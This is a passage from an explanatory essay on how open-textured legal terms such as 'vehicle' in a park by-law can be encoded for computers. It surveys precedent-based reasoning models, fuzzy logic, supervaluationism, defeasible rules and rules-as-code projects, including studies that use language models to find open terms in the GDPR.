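Gardner's program counted a question as hard if a stored example supported the opposite answer. Courts in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, use past decisions more strictly and usually have to follow those of higher courts. An encoder could therefore leave Vehicle(x) undefined, store court decisions about particular objects, and let the program work out what they imply about the next object.

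A new object always differs in some way from the objects in past decisions. Suppose a court has held that a slow motorised cart is a vehicle under the park by-law. That ruling seems to settle the question for an identical cart painted green, but perhaps not for a motorised wheelchair. A program that applies past decisions needs a way to tell which differences matter.

### Programs that argue from cases

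Kevin Ashley's 1980s program HYPO dealt with American trade-secret law, under which a company can sue someone who has wrongly taken confidential information, such as a formula. HYPO described cases by dimensions, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*). A dimension can have degrees. For example, a company's claim weakens as the company reveals the formula to more outsiders.

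HYPO built arguments in three steps. In a dispute about the wheelchair, the council would first cite the cart case because it has the most in common with the dispute. The rider would reply that he needs the wheelchair for medical reasons, while the cart's driver had no such need, and would cite a decision that went the other way. The council would then look for differences between that decision and the present dispute. This process gives a lawyer the best arguments for each side but does not decide the case.

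Later programs mostly used factors, which are either present or absent. CATO, a tutoring system that Vincent Aleven described in 1997, arranged factors in a hierarchy so a student could argue that two different facts mattered for the same underlying reason. Karl Branting's GREBE (1991) combined rules with past cases and represented each case as a network of linked facts. People had to read every case and code its factors by hand until 2009, when Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus published a system that detected factors in the text.

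### The reason model

On a simple view of precedent, each decision lays down a rule that later courts apply. If a court held that the cart was a vehicle because it had a motor, the rule would be that anything with a motor is a vehicle. But later courts often narrow such rules in cases the first court did not consider. If they can rewrite a rule whenever they dislike its result, the rule hardly seems to bind them.

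The philosopher John Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, offers a different account, the reason model, which builds on a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In this model, an earlier decision shows which reasons the court considered more important, and later courts must respect that ranking.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent as a triple, written here as (S, R, o). S is the set of all factors present in the case, o is the outcome, and R is the court's reason, a set of some or all of the factors in S that favour o.

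The decision ranks R above the opposing factors in S. If R outweighed all of them together, it also outweighs any smaller selection of them, and it would still outweigh them with more factors added on its own side. Writing A < B for "B outranks A", we get:

A < B if A contains only opposing factors from S, and B contains all of R and favours o

A later court may reach any decision that does not create a contradiction, meaning a pair of reasons that each outrank the other.

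Suppose that having a motor and being heavy are factors in favour of calling something a vehicle, and that being slow and meeting a medical need are factors against. The court's decision about the first cart is:

({motor, slow}, {motor}, vehicle)

It follows that {slow} < {motor}. A second slow motorised cart comes before another court. To hold that it is not a vehicle, the court would have to rely on its slowness, since nothing else counts against it. That would mean {motor} < {slow}, which contradicts the first decision, so the court has to hold that the second cart is a vehicle.

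Now suppose the object is a slow motorised wheelchair, with the factors motor, slow and medical need. The court can decide either way. It still cannot hold that the wheelchair is not a vehicle merely because it is slow, but it can do so because of medical need, which ranks medical need above the motor ({motor} < {medical need}). This is consistent with the first decision, because the first court never weighed medical need. The court could also hold that the wheelchair is a vehicle because it has a motor, which would rank the motor above slowness and medical need together.

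Under these definitions, a precedent forces its outcome in a new case if the new case has every factor in the precedent's reason and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The table shows what the precedents force before and after a court decides that the slow wheelchair is not a vehicle.

| New object | After the cart decision | If the wheelchair decision rests on medical need | If it rests on medical need and slowness |
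| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow motorised cart | vehicle | vehicle | vehicle |
| Slow motorised wheelchair | open | not a vehicle | not a vehicle |
| Motorised wheelchair that is not slow | open | not a vehicle | open |
| Slow, heavy motorised wheelchair | open | open | open |

The last two columns differ only in the court's stated reason. A court that cites only medical need also settles the case of faster wheelchairs, while a court that also cites slowness leaves that case for later. If the reason always includes every factor on the winning side, the reason model becomes what Horty once called the result model. Later courts then have to follow a precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent.

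The reason model also explains how courts can narrow rules and still be bound by them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, held that a later court may only add conditions to an earlier rule, and that the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of every case that relied on it. A court could narrow "anything with a motor is a vehicle" by adding "unless someone needs it for medical reasons", but not by adding "unless it is slow", because the first cart was slow. The ranking gives the same answers. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* shows that the two models of precedent are equivalent, and argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons than as making and changing rules.

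### From precedents to predicates

The reason model originally covered disputes that either the plaintiff or the defendant wins. Horty (2022), in *Open Texture and Defeasible Semantic Constraint*, suggested adapting it to open-textured predicates in general. Each decision then settles whether the predicate applies, as in the cart example, instead of which side wins.

Heydari and Leowald give a similar example. A court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds that endanger pedestrians, even though people use it for recreation. A motorised scooter that poses the same danger must therefore count as a vehicle too. A child's tricycle must not count as one, because it has no feature that supports the prohibition. The court may decide either way about an ambulance, since nobody has weighed its emergency function.

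The ambulance is an odd example for a theory of what "vehicle" means, because the doubt is whether it falls under an exception. Medical need likewise seems a better reason to admit a wheelchair than to deny that it is a vehicle. The mathematics works for any predicate, so an encoder could attach the ranking to Excepted(x) instead. She should use whichever predicate the court decided. Otherwise, a decision meant to let wheelchairs into one park might also exempt them from a rule about brakes.

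Heydari and Leowald think Horty showed that we don't need Hart's settled core, because the ranking of reasons determines when a court must apply a word. This is doubtful for the most familiar cases. People seldom go to court over whether an ordinary car is a vehicle, so court records may contain no decision about one. The electric car driven through the park at walking pace is motorized and heavy, but slow and quiet. If quietness is a factor against calling something a vehicle, the cart decision leaves the question open, because the court did not weigh quietness. Under the reason model, a court could still decide that the car is not a vehicle, although hardly any driver would agree.

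An encoder can fix this by storing undisputed classifications as if they were precedents. The program would then give the right answer for the car, but based on what people already agree on, which is very close to Hart's core.

Horty extends the model to ordinary language, arguing that people reason from precedent outside the law too. He gives the example of two parents who agree to respect each other's decisions about their children. Each decision binds the other parent because of that agreement. Speakers of a language have usually made no such agreement, so if one calls a new gadget a vehicle, the others can simply call it something else. The model therefore suits a by-law, which somebody has authority to apply, better than it suits everyday talk.

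### Hardness as a matter of consistency

The reason model defines hard cases exactly. A case is hard if both outcomes are consistent with the precedents, and easy if only one is, so the second cart is an easy case and the first wheelchair is a hard one. Once a program has the factors and the precedents, it can check whether a case is hard without predicting what lawyers would think.

This avoids a problem with Gardner's test, which tended to mark more questions as hard as it gained examples. In the reason model, if a precedent forces an outcome, adding more decisions cannot reopen the question as long as all the decisions are consistent with one another. Heydari and Leowald conclude that open texture leaves fewer cases undecided as precedents accumulate.

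That is right for a fixed list of factors. Suppose there are five factors on each side, so an object can have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The cart decision requires the answer "vehicle" for every combination that includes a motor and no opposing factor except possibly slowness. The other four factors in favour can each be present or absent, as can slowness, so the decision covers 2⁴ × 2 = 32 combinations. Further decisions would settle others, and with enough of them the program could look up every answer, as in Hart's imaginary world, where the features are finite in number and all known.

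If someone finds a sixth factor against calling something a vehicle, there are 2,048 combinations, and the cart decision still covers only 32. So the share of cases that the precedents settle can fall even though no court has changed its mind. Whether open texture narrows over time depends on whether courts settle combinations faster than people find new factors, which the model cannot predict.

The order of the cases also matters. Suppose the wheelchair had come first, and the court had held that it was not a vehicle because it was slow. That decision would rank {motor} < {slow}, and the next court would have to hold that the slow cart was not a vehicle either. The objects and factors are the same as before, but the answer for the cart is the opposite, so consistency with precedent does not show that the first court chose well.

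Real courts also contradict one another. If one court held that the slow cart was a vehicle and another held that an identical cart was not, the precedents would require both answers. Someone encoding the rule would then need to know which court has more authority, or whether the later decision has overruled the earlier one.

### Degrees of hardness

Zheng, Grossi and Verheij (2021), in *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions*, provide for such conflicts and sort questions into more than two classes. Their theory starts with a set of past cases, some of which may rank above others. A question has two arguments, one for a "yes" and one for a "no". Each argument goes from a description of the situation to an answer, and gets the strongest label that fits it:

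- **Conclusive:** at least one past case fits the description, and every case that fits it has this answer.
- **Presumptive:** this answer appears in a case that ranks at least as high as every other case that fits the description.
- **Coherent:** some past case fits the description and has this answer.
- **Incoherent:** no past case does both.

A question is easier if one argument is much stronger than the other. Where the gap is the same, it is easier if the arguments themselves are stronger. Only seven pairs of labels are possible, since a conclusive argument on one side leaves the other side with an incoherent one. From easiest to hardest, they are:

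1. conclusive and incoherent
2. presumptive and incoherent
3. presumptive and coherent
4. coherent and incoherent
5. presumptive and presumptive
6. coherent and coherent
7. incoherent and incoherent

A direct clash between two leading cases therefore counts as easier than a question on which there is no decision at all.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to New York cases about accidents outside the state. The courts had to decide whether to use the territorial rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. Among the cases studied, every decision on a tort (a civil wrong such as negligent driving) from 1938 to 1959 used the rule, so whether to use it was a question of the easiest type. In *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* (1961), the court made an exception for damages, and the question became one of the fifth type. In the landmark case *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), the court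 adopted a different rule, under which the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute applies. Because *Babcock* ranked above the older cases, the question then became one of the third type.

So new decisions can make an easy question harder, which seems to contradict the claim that precedents steadily narrow the open cases. This happened partly because Zheng and colleagues' model recorded all the cases simply as torts, although *Kilberg* was a claim against an airline and the earlier claims involved drivers and a travel guide. If the model had recorded the type of defendant, *Kilberg* might have left the question about drivers as easy as before. But *Babcock* did concern a driver, and it broke with the earlier decisions.

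The two theories agree on the first two park cases. After the cart decision, whether the rule covers a second slow motorised cart is the easiest type of question. If the slow wheelchair's description includes its medical purpose, no past case fits, so the question is the hardest type.

The reason model and the 2021 theory give different results for a motorised cart that is known not to be slow. In the reason model, the first decision settles this case, because if a motor outweighs slowness, it is also enough when the cart is not slow. The 2021 theory compares descriptions without recording which side each fact favours. No past case fits the description "has a motor and is not slow", so the question is again of the hardest type. This theory's finer scale is useful when precedents conflict, but the reason model is better for identifying new cases that are even clearer than old ones. Zheng and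 colleagues illustrated their scale with invented examples and the New York cases, but did not compare it with how hard lawyers find the questions.

### Somebody has to find the factors

Under either theory, somebody still has to classify the new object. To use the cart decision, they must decide whether the object has a motor and whether it is slow. These factors can be open-textured too. For example, if a bicycle's motor helps only while the rider pedals, it is unclear whether the factor "motor" is present.

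A program can handle speed more easily if it stores it as a dimension. If a court has held that a cart with a top speed of 8 km/h is a vehicle, and higher speeds favour that answer, then an otherwise identical cart that reaches 10 km/h is also a vehicle. The decision doesn't settle whether a cart that reaches only 6 km/h is one. This method doesn't require anyone to define where "slow" begins, but someone still has to decide that top speed is what matters.

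Precedents can also help settle whether a factor is present. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, imagine two parents, Jo and Jack, and their children, Emma and Max. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and she handed in her homework but was inattentive at school. Jo decides that Emma tidied her room and so behaved well at home, that she misbehaved at school, and that good behaviour at home matters more, so Emma gets ice cream. The next day Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream.

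If the parents record only the basic facts and the result, Jo's decision shows that folding clothes outranks throwing toys and being inattentive. That doesn't cover making a bed or interrupting a teacher, so Jack can refuse. If they also record the intermediate steps, Max counts as another child who behaved well at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack has to say yes.

Trevor Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors are not part of the law. He thinks researchers create them to describe how judges reason, so they should not bind anyone. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade secrets, but they want a theory of reasoning about norms in general. An encoder has good grounds for recording an intermediate step, such as that a pedal-assisted bicycle is not motorised, if the court's judgment states it. If she inferred the step herself, she should not treat it as a precedent.

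A hierarchy of factors also needs a lowest level. Canavotto and Horty define the factors at that level, which they call base-level factors, as concepts "about whose application there is no disagreement". This makes the theory easier to state, but nobody can guarantee that people will keep agreeing. "Gave birth to the child" and "produced the egg" might both have looked like base-level factors before mitochondrial donation made the second doubtful.

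The encoder also has to identify the court's reason. A judge may write that the cart is a vehicle because it has a motor and could hurt someone, without making clear whether either fact alone would have been enough. Two careful readers could therefore encode the same judgment as different precedents. As the wheelchair table shows, that difference can determine whether a later case is easy or hard.

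### The factor that nobody listed

If the council's encoder had not thought of medical need, the wheelchair would have the same description as the cart, {motor, slow}, and the program would infer that the wheelchair must be a vehicle. An exact definition of hardness is therefore no better than Gardner's test at detecting a feature that nobody recorded.

Adding every possible feature would cause the opposite problem. The second cart is green, and the first court never weighed greenness. If greenness were a factor against calling something a vehicle, the first cart decision would no longer settle the second case. Someone has to decide that colour is irrelevant to the by-law and that medical need may be relevant. The ranking cannot do this, because it only compares factors that people have already chosen. Fuller would choose them by asking what the by-law is for.

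A defender of the reason model can reply that this criticism expects too much. Horty asks both how precedent constrains later courts and how it leaves them room to develop the law. An account that forced an answer in every case could not explain that room. When the wheelchair presents a new factor, the law leaves the court free to decide either way, so the model is right to allow both outcomes. The court's decision then extends the ranking for later courts.

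This is a good reply for a theory of common law. It also suggests using the model in programs that apply norms. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, considers the model a suitable candidate for combining norms that people write by hand with norms that a machine learns from examples. A program for the park could decide the cases whose outcomes are forced by its precedents and send the others to a warden. If the council gave her the authority, her decisions would become new precedents. She would have to record her reason as well as her answer, since the program needs both.

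The reply does not help the wheelchair user whose medical need is not on the program's list of factors. A court can recognise a new factor when someone points it out during a hearing, but the warden sees a case that the program has classed as easy only if the user has a way to call her.

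## Do degrees, gaps or exceptions in the logic help?

In the formula for the park by-law, Vehicle(x) must be either true or false, because first-order logic has only two truth values. Someone might reply that the encoder chose the wrong logic, and that "vehicle" may fit better in one where a statement can be partly true, lack a truth value, or hold until an exception defeats it.

We can test this reply on two objects. An ordinary bicycle is a kind of borderline case that anyone drafting a park by-law knows about. A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person with weak legs wears in order to walk. Suppose the encoder had never heard of exoskeletons, and her program records only whether an object has wheels, has a motor and carries a person. The exoskeleton has a motor and bears its user's weight, so a clerk records that it has a motor and carries a person. But people would doubt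 that it is a vehicle mainly because its user wears it, which the program doesn't record.

### Degrees

In fuzzy logic, a statement can have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so "a bicycle is a vehicle" might have the value 0.6. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023) calls fuzzy logic the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists. According to *An information-based discussion of borderline cases*, Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in the 1960s, wanted computers to represent the words people use to summarise complex situations. He was not trying to contribute to the philosophy of vagueness. *Foundations of Fuzzy Reasoning* gives an argument with no counterpart in classical logic: Socrates is very healthy, healthy men live a long time, so Socrates will live a very long time.

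Suppose the encoder gives an object 0.4 for having a motor, 0.4 for carrying a person and 0.2 for having wheels. A car scores 1, a bicycle 0.6 and a picnic blanket 0. Under the usual rules, the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger. If a bicycle b straddles the park boundary and InPark(b) is 0.8, then "b is a vehicle and b is in the park" has the value 0.6. Some fuzzy logics multiply the values instead, which gives 0.48.

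A warden must either admit a bicycle or keep it out, so the council has to choose a threshold. If it bans everything with a combined value of at least 0.5, the bicycle on the boundary has to leave under the first method and may stay under the second. Either way, the threshold divides objects into two classes as sharply as a classical predicate would. Degrees are more useful when the result can also vary by degree, such as an entrance fee proportional to the combined value.

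It is also unclear where the numbers should come from. A survey like Tobia's can show how many people call a carriage a vehicle, but not to what degree it is one. The numbers could instead be based on distance from a typical example. In *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, Kendrick treats "a car is more of a vehicle than a scooter" as true if the car is closer to the exemplar of "vehicle". Someone still has to decide which features count towards the distance. Zeifert's point about penguins also applies, since an atypical vehicle may be fully a vehicle. That objection is not conclusive, because the psychologist Hampton defends a version of prototype theory against the argument that typicality and degree of membership are fundamentally different.

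Past decisions are a better source if there are enough of them. Bench-Capon and Visser describe a formula that de Wildt derived in 1993 from a long line of court decisions on the term "suitable employment" in Dutch unemployment law. The formula gives each circumstance a weight, and a job is suitable if the weighted total exceeds a threshold. The weights and threshold have a basis only because the courts had already settled most of the term's boundaries.

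The park scores work tolerably well for the bicycle, since 0.6 at least shows some doubt. They work badly for the exoskeleton, which scores 0.8 because it has a motor and carries a person. A threshold of 0.7 would let in the bicycle and keep out the woman wearing the exoskeleton. Nobody could tell from the 0.8 that the encoder had failed to consider the feature that matters most. In *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Formal Argumentation*, Tettamanzi, Liao and colleagues propose graded categories for open texture in legal interpretation and try them on a case from medically assisted reproduction. A degree can represent the doubt in such a case once somebody has noticed it.

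### Gaps

An encoder can also let the program give no answer. Bench-Capon and Visser describe how Schild did this in work on legal logic programs published in 1989 and 1993. He stated sufficient conditions for a concept to apply and, separately, sufficient conditions for it not to apply. If an object meets neither set, the program draws no conclusion. For the park, the two conditions might be:

1. Vehicle(x) if Motor(x) and CarriesPerson(x)
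2. NotVehicle(x) if NoMotor(x) and NoWheels(x)

A car meets the first condition and a picnic blanket meets the second. A bicycle meets neither, because it has wheels but no motor, so the program refers it to the warden. This is better than negation as failure, which would have concluded that the bicycle is not a vehicle.

A partial definition also leaves some unforeseen objects to the warden. A delivery robot with wheels and a motor but no passenger would meet neither condition, so it would go to the warden. The exoskeleton would not, because it meets the first condition. The encoder could add Wheels(x) to that condition, but then the program would leave snowmobiles to the warden too. Narrower conditions leave more cases to the warden, and the encoder still can't be sure that a condition is sufficient for an object with a feature she has never thought of.

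Supervaluationism is a more systematic theory of gaps. It starts from the idea that people can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, called sharpenings. *Vagueness, response-dependence and rule-following* (2005) connects this with a view of vagueness as incomplete meaning, on which borderline cases are those where we lack sufficient instruction about how to use the word. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the encoder accepts three sharpenings of "vehicle":

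| A vehicle is anything that … | Car | Bicycle | Picnic blanket | Exoskeleton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| carries a person and has wheels or a motor | yes | yes | no | yes |
| carries a person and has a motor | yes | no | no | yes |
| has a motor | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Result** | true | neither | false | true |

The bicycle again falls into a gap, as it should. Supervaluationism also preserves penumbral connections, the logical relations between statements about borderline cases. Take two bicycles that differ only in colour. "The red one is a vehicle and the green one is not" is false on every sharpening, because each sharpening treats the two alike. Fuzzy logic gives the sentence the lower of its two halves' values, 0.6 and 0.4, so it comes out as 0.4 true, although nobody would accept it.

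Settling each sentence's truth value by a majority of the sharpenings would fill the gaps, but it can make two sentences true and their conjunction false. Suppose "the bicycle is a vehicle" is true on the first and second of three sharpenings, and "the canoe is a vehicle" is true on the first and third. Each sentence is true on a majority, but "both are vehicles" is true only on the first. More generally, *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) proves that supervaluationism is the only method that meets five conditions: it works for any set of classical sharpenings; it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts; it matches the sharpenings when they agree on everything; it judges each sentence only by that sentence's truth values on the sharpenings; and every sharpening makes a difference to the outcome in some circumstances.

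This is a strong argument for supervaluationism over other ways of combining sharpenings, but the theorem takes the sharpenings as given. In the table, "the exoskeleton is a vehicle" is true because all three sharpenings agree. A fourth that required wheels would have made the sentence neither true nor false. A careful encoder might have included one with hovercraft in mind, but it would have flagged the exoskeleton only by luck. No sharpening depends on whether people wear the object, because she had no reason to think of that.

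Even when a logic leaves a gap where a concept is unsettled, the gap does not decide the case. List and colleagues describe a nineteenth-century dispute in New York in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. If both the everyday and the scientific meanings of "fish" are acceptable, it is neither true nor false that whale oil is fish oil. The court still had to decide whether the defendant owed the money, and it chose the everyday meaning, which made him liable for the fee.

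A recent program for Italian criminal law works in a similar way. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) needed to represent how closely a stolen object was attached to the victim's body, which helps distinguish robbery from theft by snatching. The law gives no objective measure, so they listed several levels of attachment and had the program work out the consequences of each. A conclusion that holds at every level does not depend on the vague term. If a photograph shows a space between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user can rule out the closer levels.

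The photograph helps because it shows a fact about the bag. Kendrick distinguishes doubt about such facts from doubt about the convention for using a word, as when two people know exactly what a scooter is like but follow different conventions for "vehicle". The warden could not learn which convention to follow from a photograph of the exoskeleton.

### Exceptions

Logicians can also build exceptions into the logic itself. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) describes a system with three types of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions. The conclusion of a defeasible rule follows if there is no contrary evidence. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. With ⇒ for a defeasible rule and ⇝ for a defeater, the encoder might write:

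1. Motor(x) ∧ CarriesPerson(x) ⇒ Vehicle(x)
2. Toy(x) ⇒ ¬Vehicle(x)
3. BoltedDown(x) ⇝ ¬Vehicle(x)

She also states that rule 2 is stronger than rule 1. Both rules apply to an electric toy car that a child sits in, and rule 2 overrides rule 1, so the toy is not a vehicle. If she had not ranked them, the program would not have concluded either way. For the truck that Fuller's patriots want to mount on a pedestal, rule 3 blocks rule 1 without showing that the truck is not a vehicle, so someone has to decide whether it is one.

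If the first two rules were classical conditionals, the toy would be both a vehicle and not a vehicle, and the encoder would have to go back and add "and not a toy" to the first rule. She would also have to edit the old rule if she wrote exceptions into rules with negation as failure, as Dovier and colleagues do when they define theft by snatching as theft with violence to the object and no proven violence to the person. With separate defeasible rules, she adds the exception and its rank and leaves the old rule as it is. This is an advantage in a statute with hundreds of provisions, because legislatures also tend to add exceptions in separate sections. It is one reason current rule languages such as *PYTHEN* (2026) give exceptions an explicit place in each rule.

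Waismann had the related idea that a word's analysis might include conditions that allow exceptions. A defeasible definition of "tall" can imply that a seven-foot man is tall without setting a height at which tallness begins. If a definition ends in "unless there is an exception", its conclusion stands until somebody establishes an exception. The definition therefore has consequences, even though it may seem to mean only that a thing is a vehicle except when it isn't.

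Defeasible rules can represent the doubt about the bicycle if the encoder adds one rule that wheeled things that carry people are vehicles and another that things without motors are not. Both rules apply to the bicycle, and if the encoder does not rank them, the program draws no conclusion.

If she wants an answer, she needs a reason to rank one rule above the other. Bench-Capon's *Open Texture and Argumentation* recounts that Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, used three principles that lawyers apply to conflicting statutes: prefer the more specific law, the more recent law, and the law with more authority. A program can apply each principle easily, but the principles can conflict. A park by-law on electric scooters is more specific than a national statute on vehicles, but the statute has more authority. Prakken at first always preferred the more specific rule, but later accepted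 that people can argue about which principle should come first. The principles also give little help with the bicycle, since the same encoder wrote both rules on the same day to explain the same word.

Jaap Hage's reason-based logic compares reasons instead of ranking whole rules. Bench-Capon and Visser explain that it treats a rule's conditions as reasons for its conclusion and uses a relation called "outweighs" to settle conflicts. Several reasons can together defeat one that is stronger than any of them alone. For example, "it is a toy" and "it is slow" might each be too weak to outweigh "it has a motor", but together they might outweigh it. People can also give reasons for claims about which reasons outweigh others, and courts can supply such rankings through precedent.

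None of this helps the woman in the exoskeleton, because Rule 1 applies to her frame and no rule opposes it, so the program concludes by default that she is using a vehicle. An exception defeats a rule only if the program contains the exception and has the facts that trigger it. Whether a warden may make an exception on the spot depends, as Schauer argued, on the legal system rather than the logic.

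### Competing readings

Sergot had worked on vague terms with Trevor Bench-Capon before he and Kowalski called for systems that could hold conflicting interpretations. Bench-Capon explains their approach with an invented benefit for pensioners whose normal home is "hard to heat". A program like the one for the Nationality Act would prompt the user to say whether a pensioner's home is hard to heat, but the user's opinion has no legal authority. Replacing the phrase with a precise measure, such as the size of the heating bill, would impose an interpretation that the courts might not share. Bench-Capon and Sergot also rejected fuzzy values and probabilities because there was no sensible way to choose the numbers, and wrote that "the appearance of precision and the appearance of generality are spurious".

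They proposed that the program contain reasons for and against applying the concept. Some derivations would then conclude "yes" and others "no", and the program would present each as an argument. The warden would read that the bicycle is a vehicle because it carries a person on wheels, and that it is not a vehicle because it has no motor. This is more useful to her than 0.6, because she can see what the disagreement is about and give a reason for her decision.

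Bench-Capon and Sergot left the choice between the arguments to the user, but hoped a program would eventually evaluate them. Researchers later attached a value, or social purpose, to each argument. In these systems, an argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience prefers the other's value. For Hart's toy car, the argument for keeping it out promotes quiet and the argument for letting it in promotes children's enjoyment. Each councillor accepts the argument whose value they rank higher. The system therefore represents what Hart called indeterminacy of aim quite accurately, but the council still has to choose the ranking.

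The encoder has supplied a reason to call the exoskeleton a vehicle and none against, so the case would look easy to the warden. A missing reason can depend on a fact very different from the features an encoder would list. Bench-Capon imagines, for example, that courts might treat any house with an occupant over eighty as hard to heat. An encoder who recorded the walls, windows and boiler would have no reason to record the occupant's age.

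*Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* (1995) argues that full automation would be unsound, because the system could defend only the interpretations its programmers had anticipated. The principles that decide whether an interpretation is lawful are also indeterminate, and so are the higher principles that govern them. The proposed system therefore has to be interactive, so that its user can add knowledge as the argument develops. The woman at the gate, or her lawyer, could then enter the reason that nobody had listed.

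Of the four repairs, only this one can deal with the exoskeleton, because a person takes part. The paper also formalises its system in ordinary first-order logic and rejects the common view that classical logic cannot represent open-textured knowledge. That counts against the idea that the choice of logic caused the problem.

### Known and unknown doubts

The repairs work for the bicycle because everyone knows the doubt is about its lack of a motor. The encoder can take 0.4 off its score, leave a gap for things with wheels but no motor, accept sharpenings that disagree about motors, or write a rule for each side. Waismann's contrast between vagueness and open texture explains why she can't do the same for the exoskeleton. She does not yet know that wearing a machine might matter, so she cannot write a score, sharpening or exception that mentions it.

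*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) draws a similarly modest conclusion about LogiKEy, a framework for trying out different logics for norms. It states that the method does not eliminate open texture, but lets people use a computer to explore ways of making a vague concept precise for a particular application and see what follows from each. An encoder who did this for "vehicle" might find that one definition bans wheelchairs, and correct it before the council installs the gate. But she could only examine the consequences for objects she had thought to describe.

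Defeasible rules make it easier to repair the program after the exoskeleton has exposed the problem. Suppose the woman complains and the council agrees with her. The encoder adds a box for "worn on the body" to the form and one more rule, ranked above rule 1:

Worn(x) ⇒ ¬Vehicle(x)

She does not have to change the other rules, and the program's conclusions about cars and toys stay the same. The gate now lets the exoskeleton in. It would also let in a man with a jet pack, which has a motor, carries a person and is worn on the body.

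## How do today's projects for encoding regulation handle open terms?

Governments and firms now encode regulations far longer than a park by-law. In an approach called "rules as code", officials publish a law both as text for people to read and as code that computers can run. Supporters want drafters to write the two together so that gaps show up before parliament votes. In *Rules as Code and Large Language Models*, Soni and Kennedy (2025) see the amount of work as a major obstacle, because modern legal systems are large and complex and people have to encode them by hand. Some researchers therefore use a language model to write the first draft. For example, in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) use one to turn legal texts into defeasible rules about what people must and may do.

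Soni and Kennedy also write that rules as code offers potential solutions to the problem of open texture. Encoding alone does not solve it, because someone still has to decide whether undefined predicates apply, such as "good character" in the Nationality Act program. How much this matters depends on how many provisions contain such terms.

### How much of a regulation is open?

Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, tried to count the open terms in four European texts: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on data protection in law enforcement, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights. They use "open-texture" to cover ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and contested concepts, so "open terms" is a better name for what they counted. They expected these texts to contain many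 open terms, so their results are not an estimate for law in general.

Two law students and two of the researchers first drew up a list of 198 open terms. Then 20 other law students worked in ten pairs. Both members of a pair read the same articles, about 5,000 words, and listed every word for which they answered "yes" to at least one of four questions:

1. Is there more than one quantity associated with the word, as with "periodically"?
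2. Does it have a broad spectrum of meanings, as "appropriate" does?
3. Do people disagree about its definition, as with "terrorism"?
4. Does it express a value, as "liberty" does?

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. When the students worked alone, the average kappa was 0.24. After each student saw the words that only their partner had listed and decided which to add, the average rose to 0.70.

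Some of this rise is probably real, because people searching 5,000 words for problem terms miss some and recognise a good example when someone points it out. But it is also easier to accept a partner's suggestion than to reject it. The researchers checked that the students gave their four reasons in similar proportions in both rounds, which is evidence against random ticking but does not rule out deference, since a student who simply trusted her partner could still have chosen a plausible reason.

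The table gives the share of clauses that contain at least one term from each list.

| Text | List by four people | List by twenty students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | 61% | 65% |
| Law Enforcement Directive | 63% | 68% |
| EU Charter | 70% | 74% |
| Human rights convention | 41% | 54% |
| All four | 59.9% | 65.9% |

These shares are high partly because a single open term is enough for a whole clause to be marked as open. If one term in ten is open and open terms are spread at random, a clause of ten terms has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of containing at least one. The same effect helps explain why a small share of difficult terms left so many of the German motorway rules incomplete.

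The result also depends on how many people have to agree. 48% of GDPR clauses contain an open term if a word counts only when both students in a pair listed it independently, and 74.8% do if one student's opinion is enough. An encoder who fears litigation has reason to use the higher figure, because it takes only one person to start a lawsuit.

She can't tell from either figure how much work a clause will cause. The students' list contains "dignity", but also "month", "years" and "any". "Month" is open because months differ in length, and a short rule can deal with that. Heydari and Leowald explain that under German law, a one-month period that would end on 31 February ends on the last day of February.

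An unmarked clause may also cause trouble later. The four questions identify words that already look doubtful, but open texture in Waismann's sense may appear only when a new case arises. Few readers would have marked "while driving" as an open term, for example. Yet Guitton and colleagues mention a Swiss driver who unbuckled his seat belt and buckled it up again while stopped at a red light. The Federal Supreme Court had to decide whether he had done this "while driving", and held that he had.

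*Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, 2025) tests whether language models can find the open terms in the GDPR. Twelve annotators assessed the models' output. GPT-3.5-turbo had an F1 score of 0.84 and Llama-2-70b-chat 0.67, out of a maximum of 1. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the right terms and adds few wrong ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the annotators again agreed little about which terms were open, so the scores are hard to interpret, and a better model would not change that. A model could still be useful for suggesting candidate terms to a person.

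### When is a Sunday night's driving?

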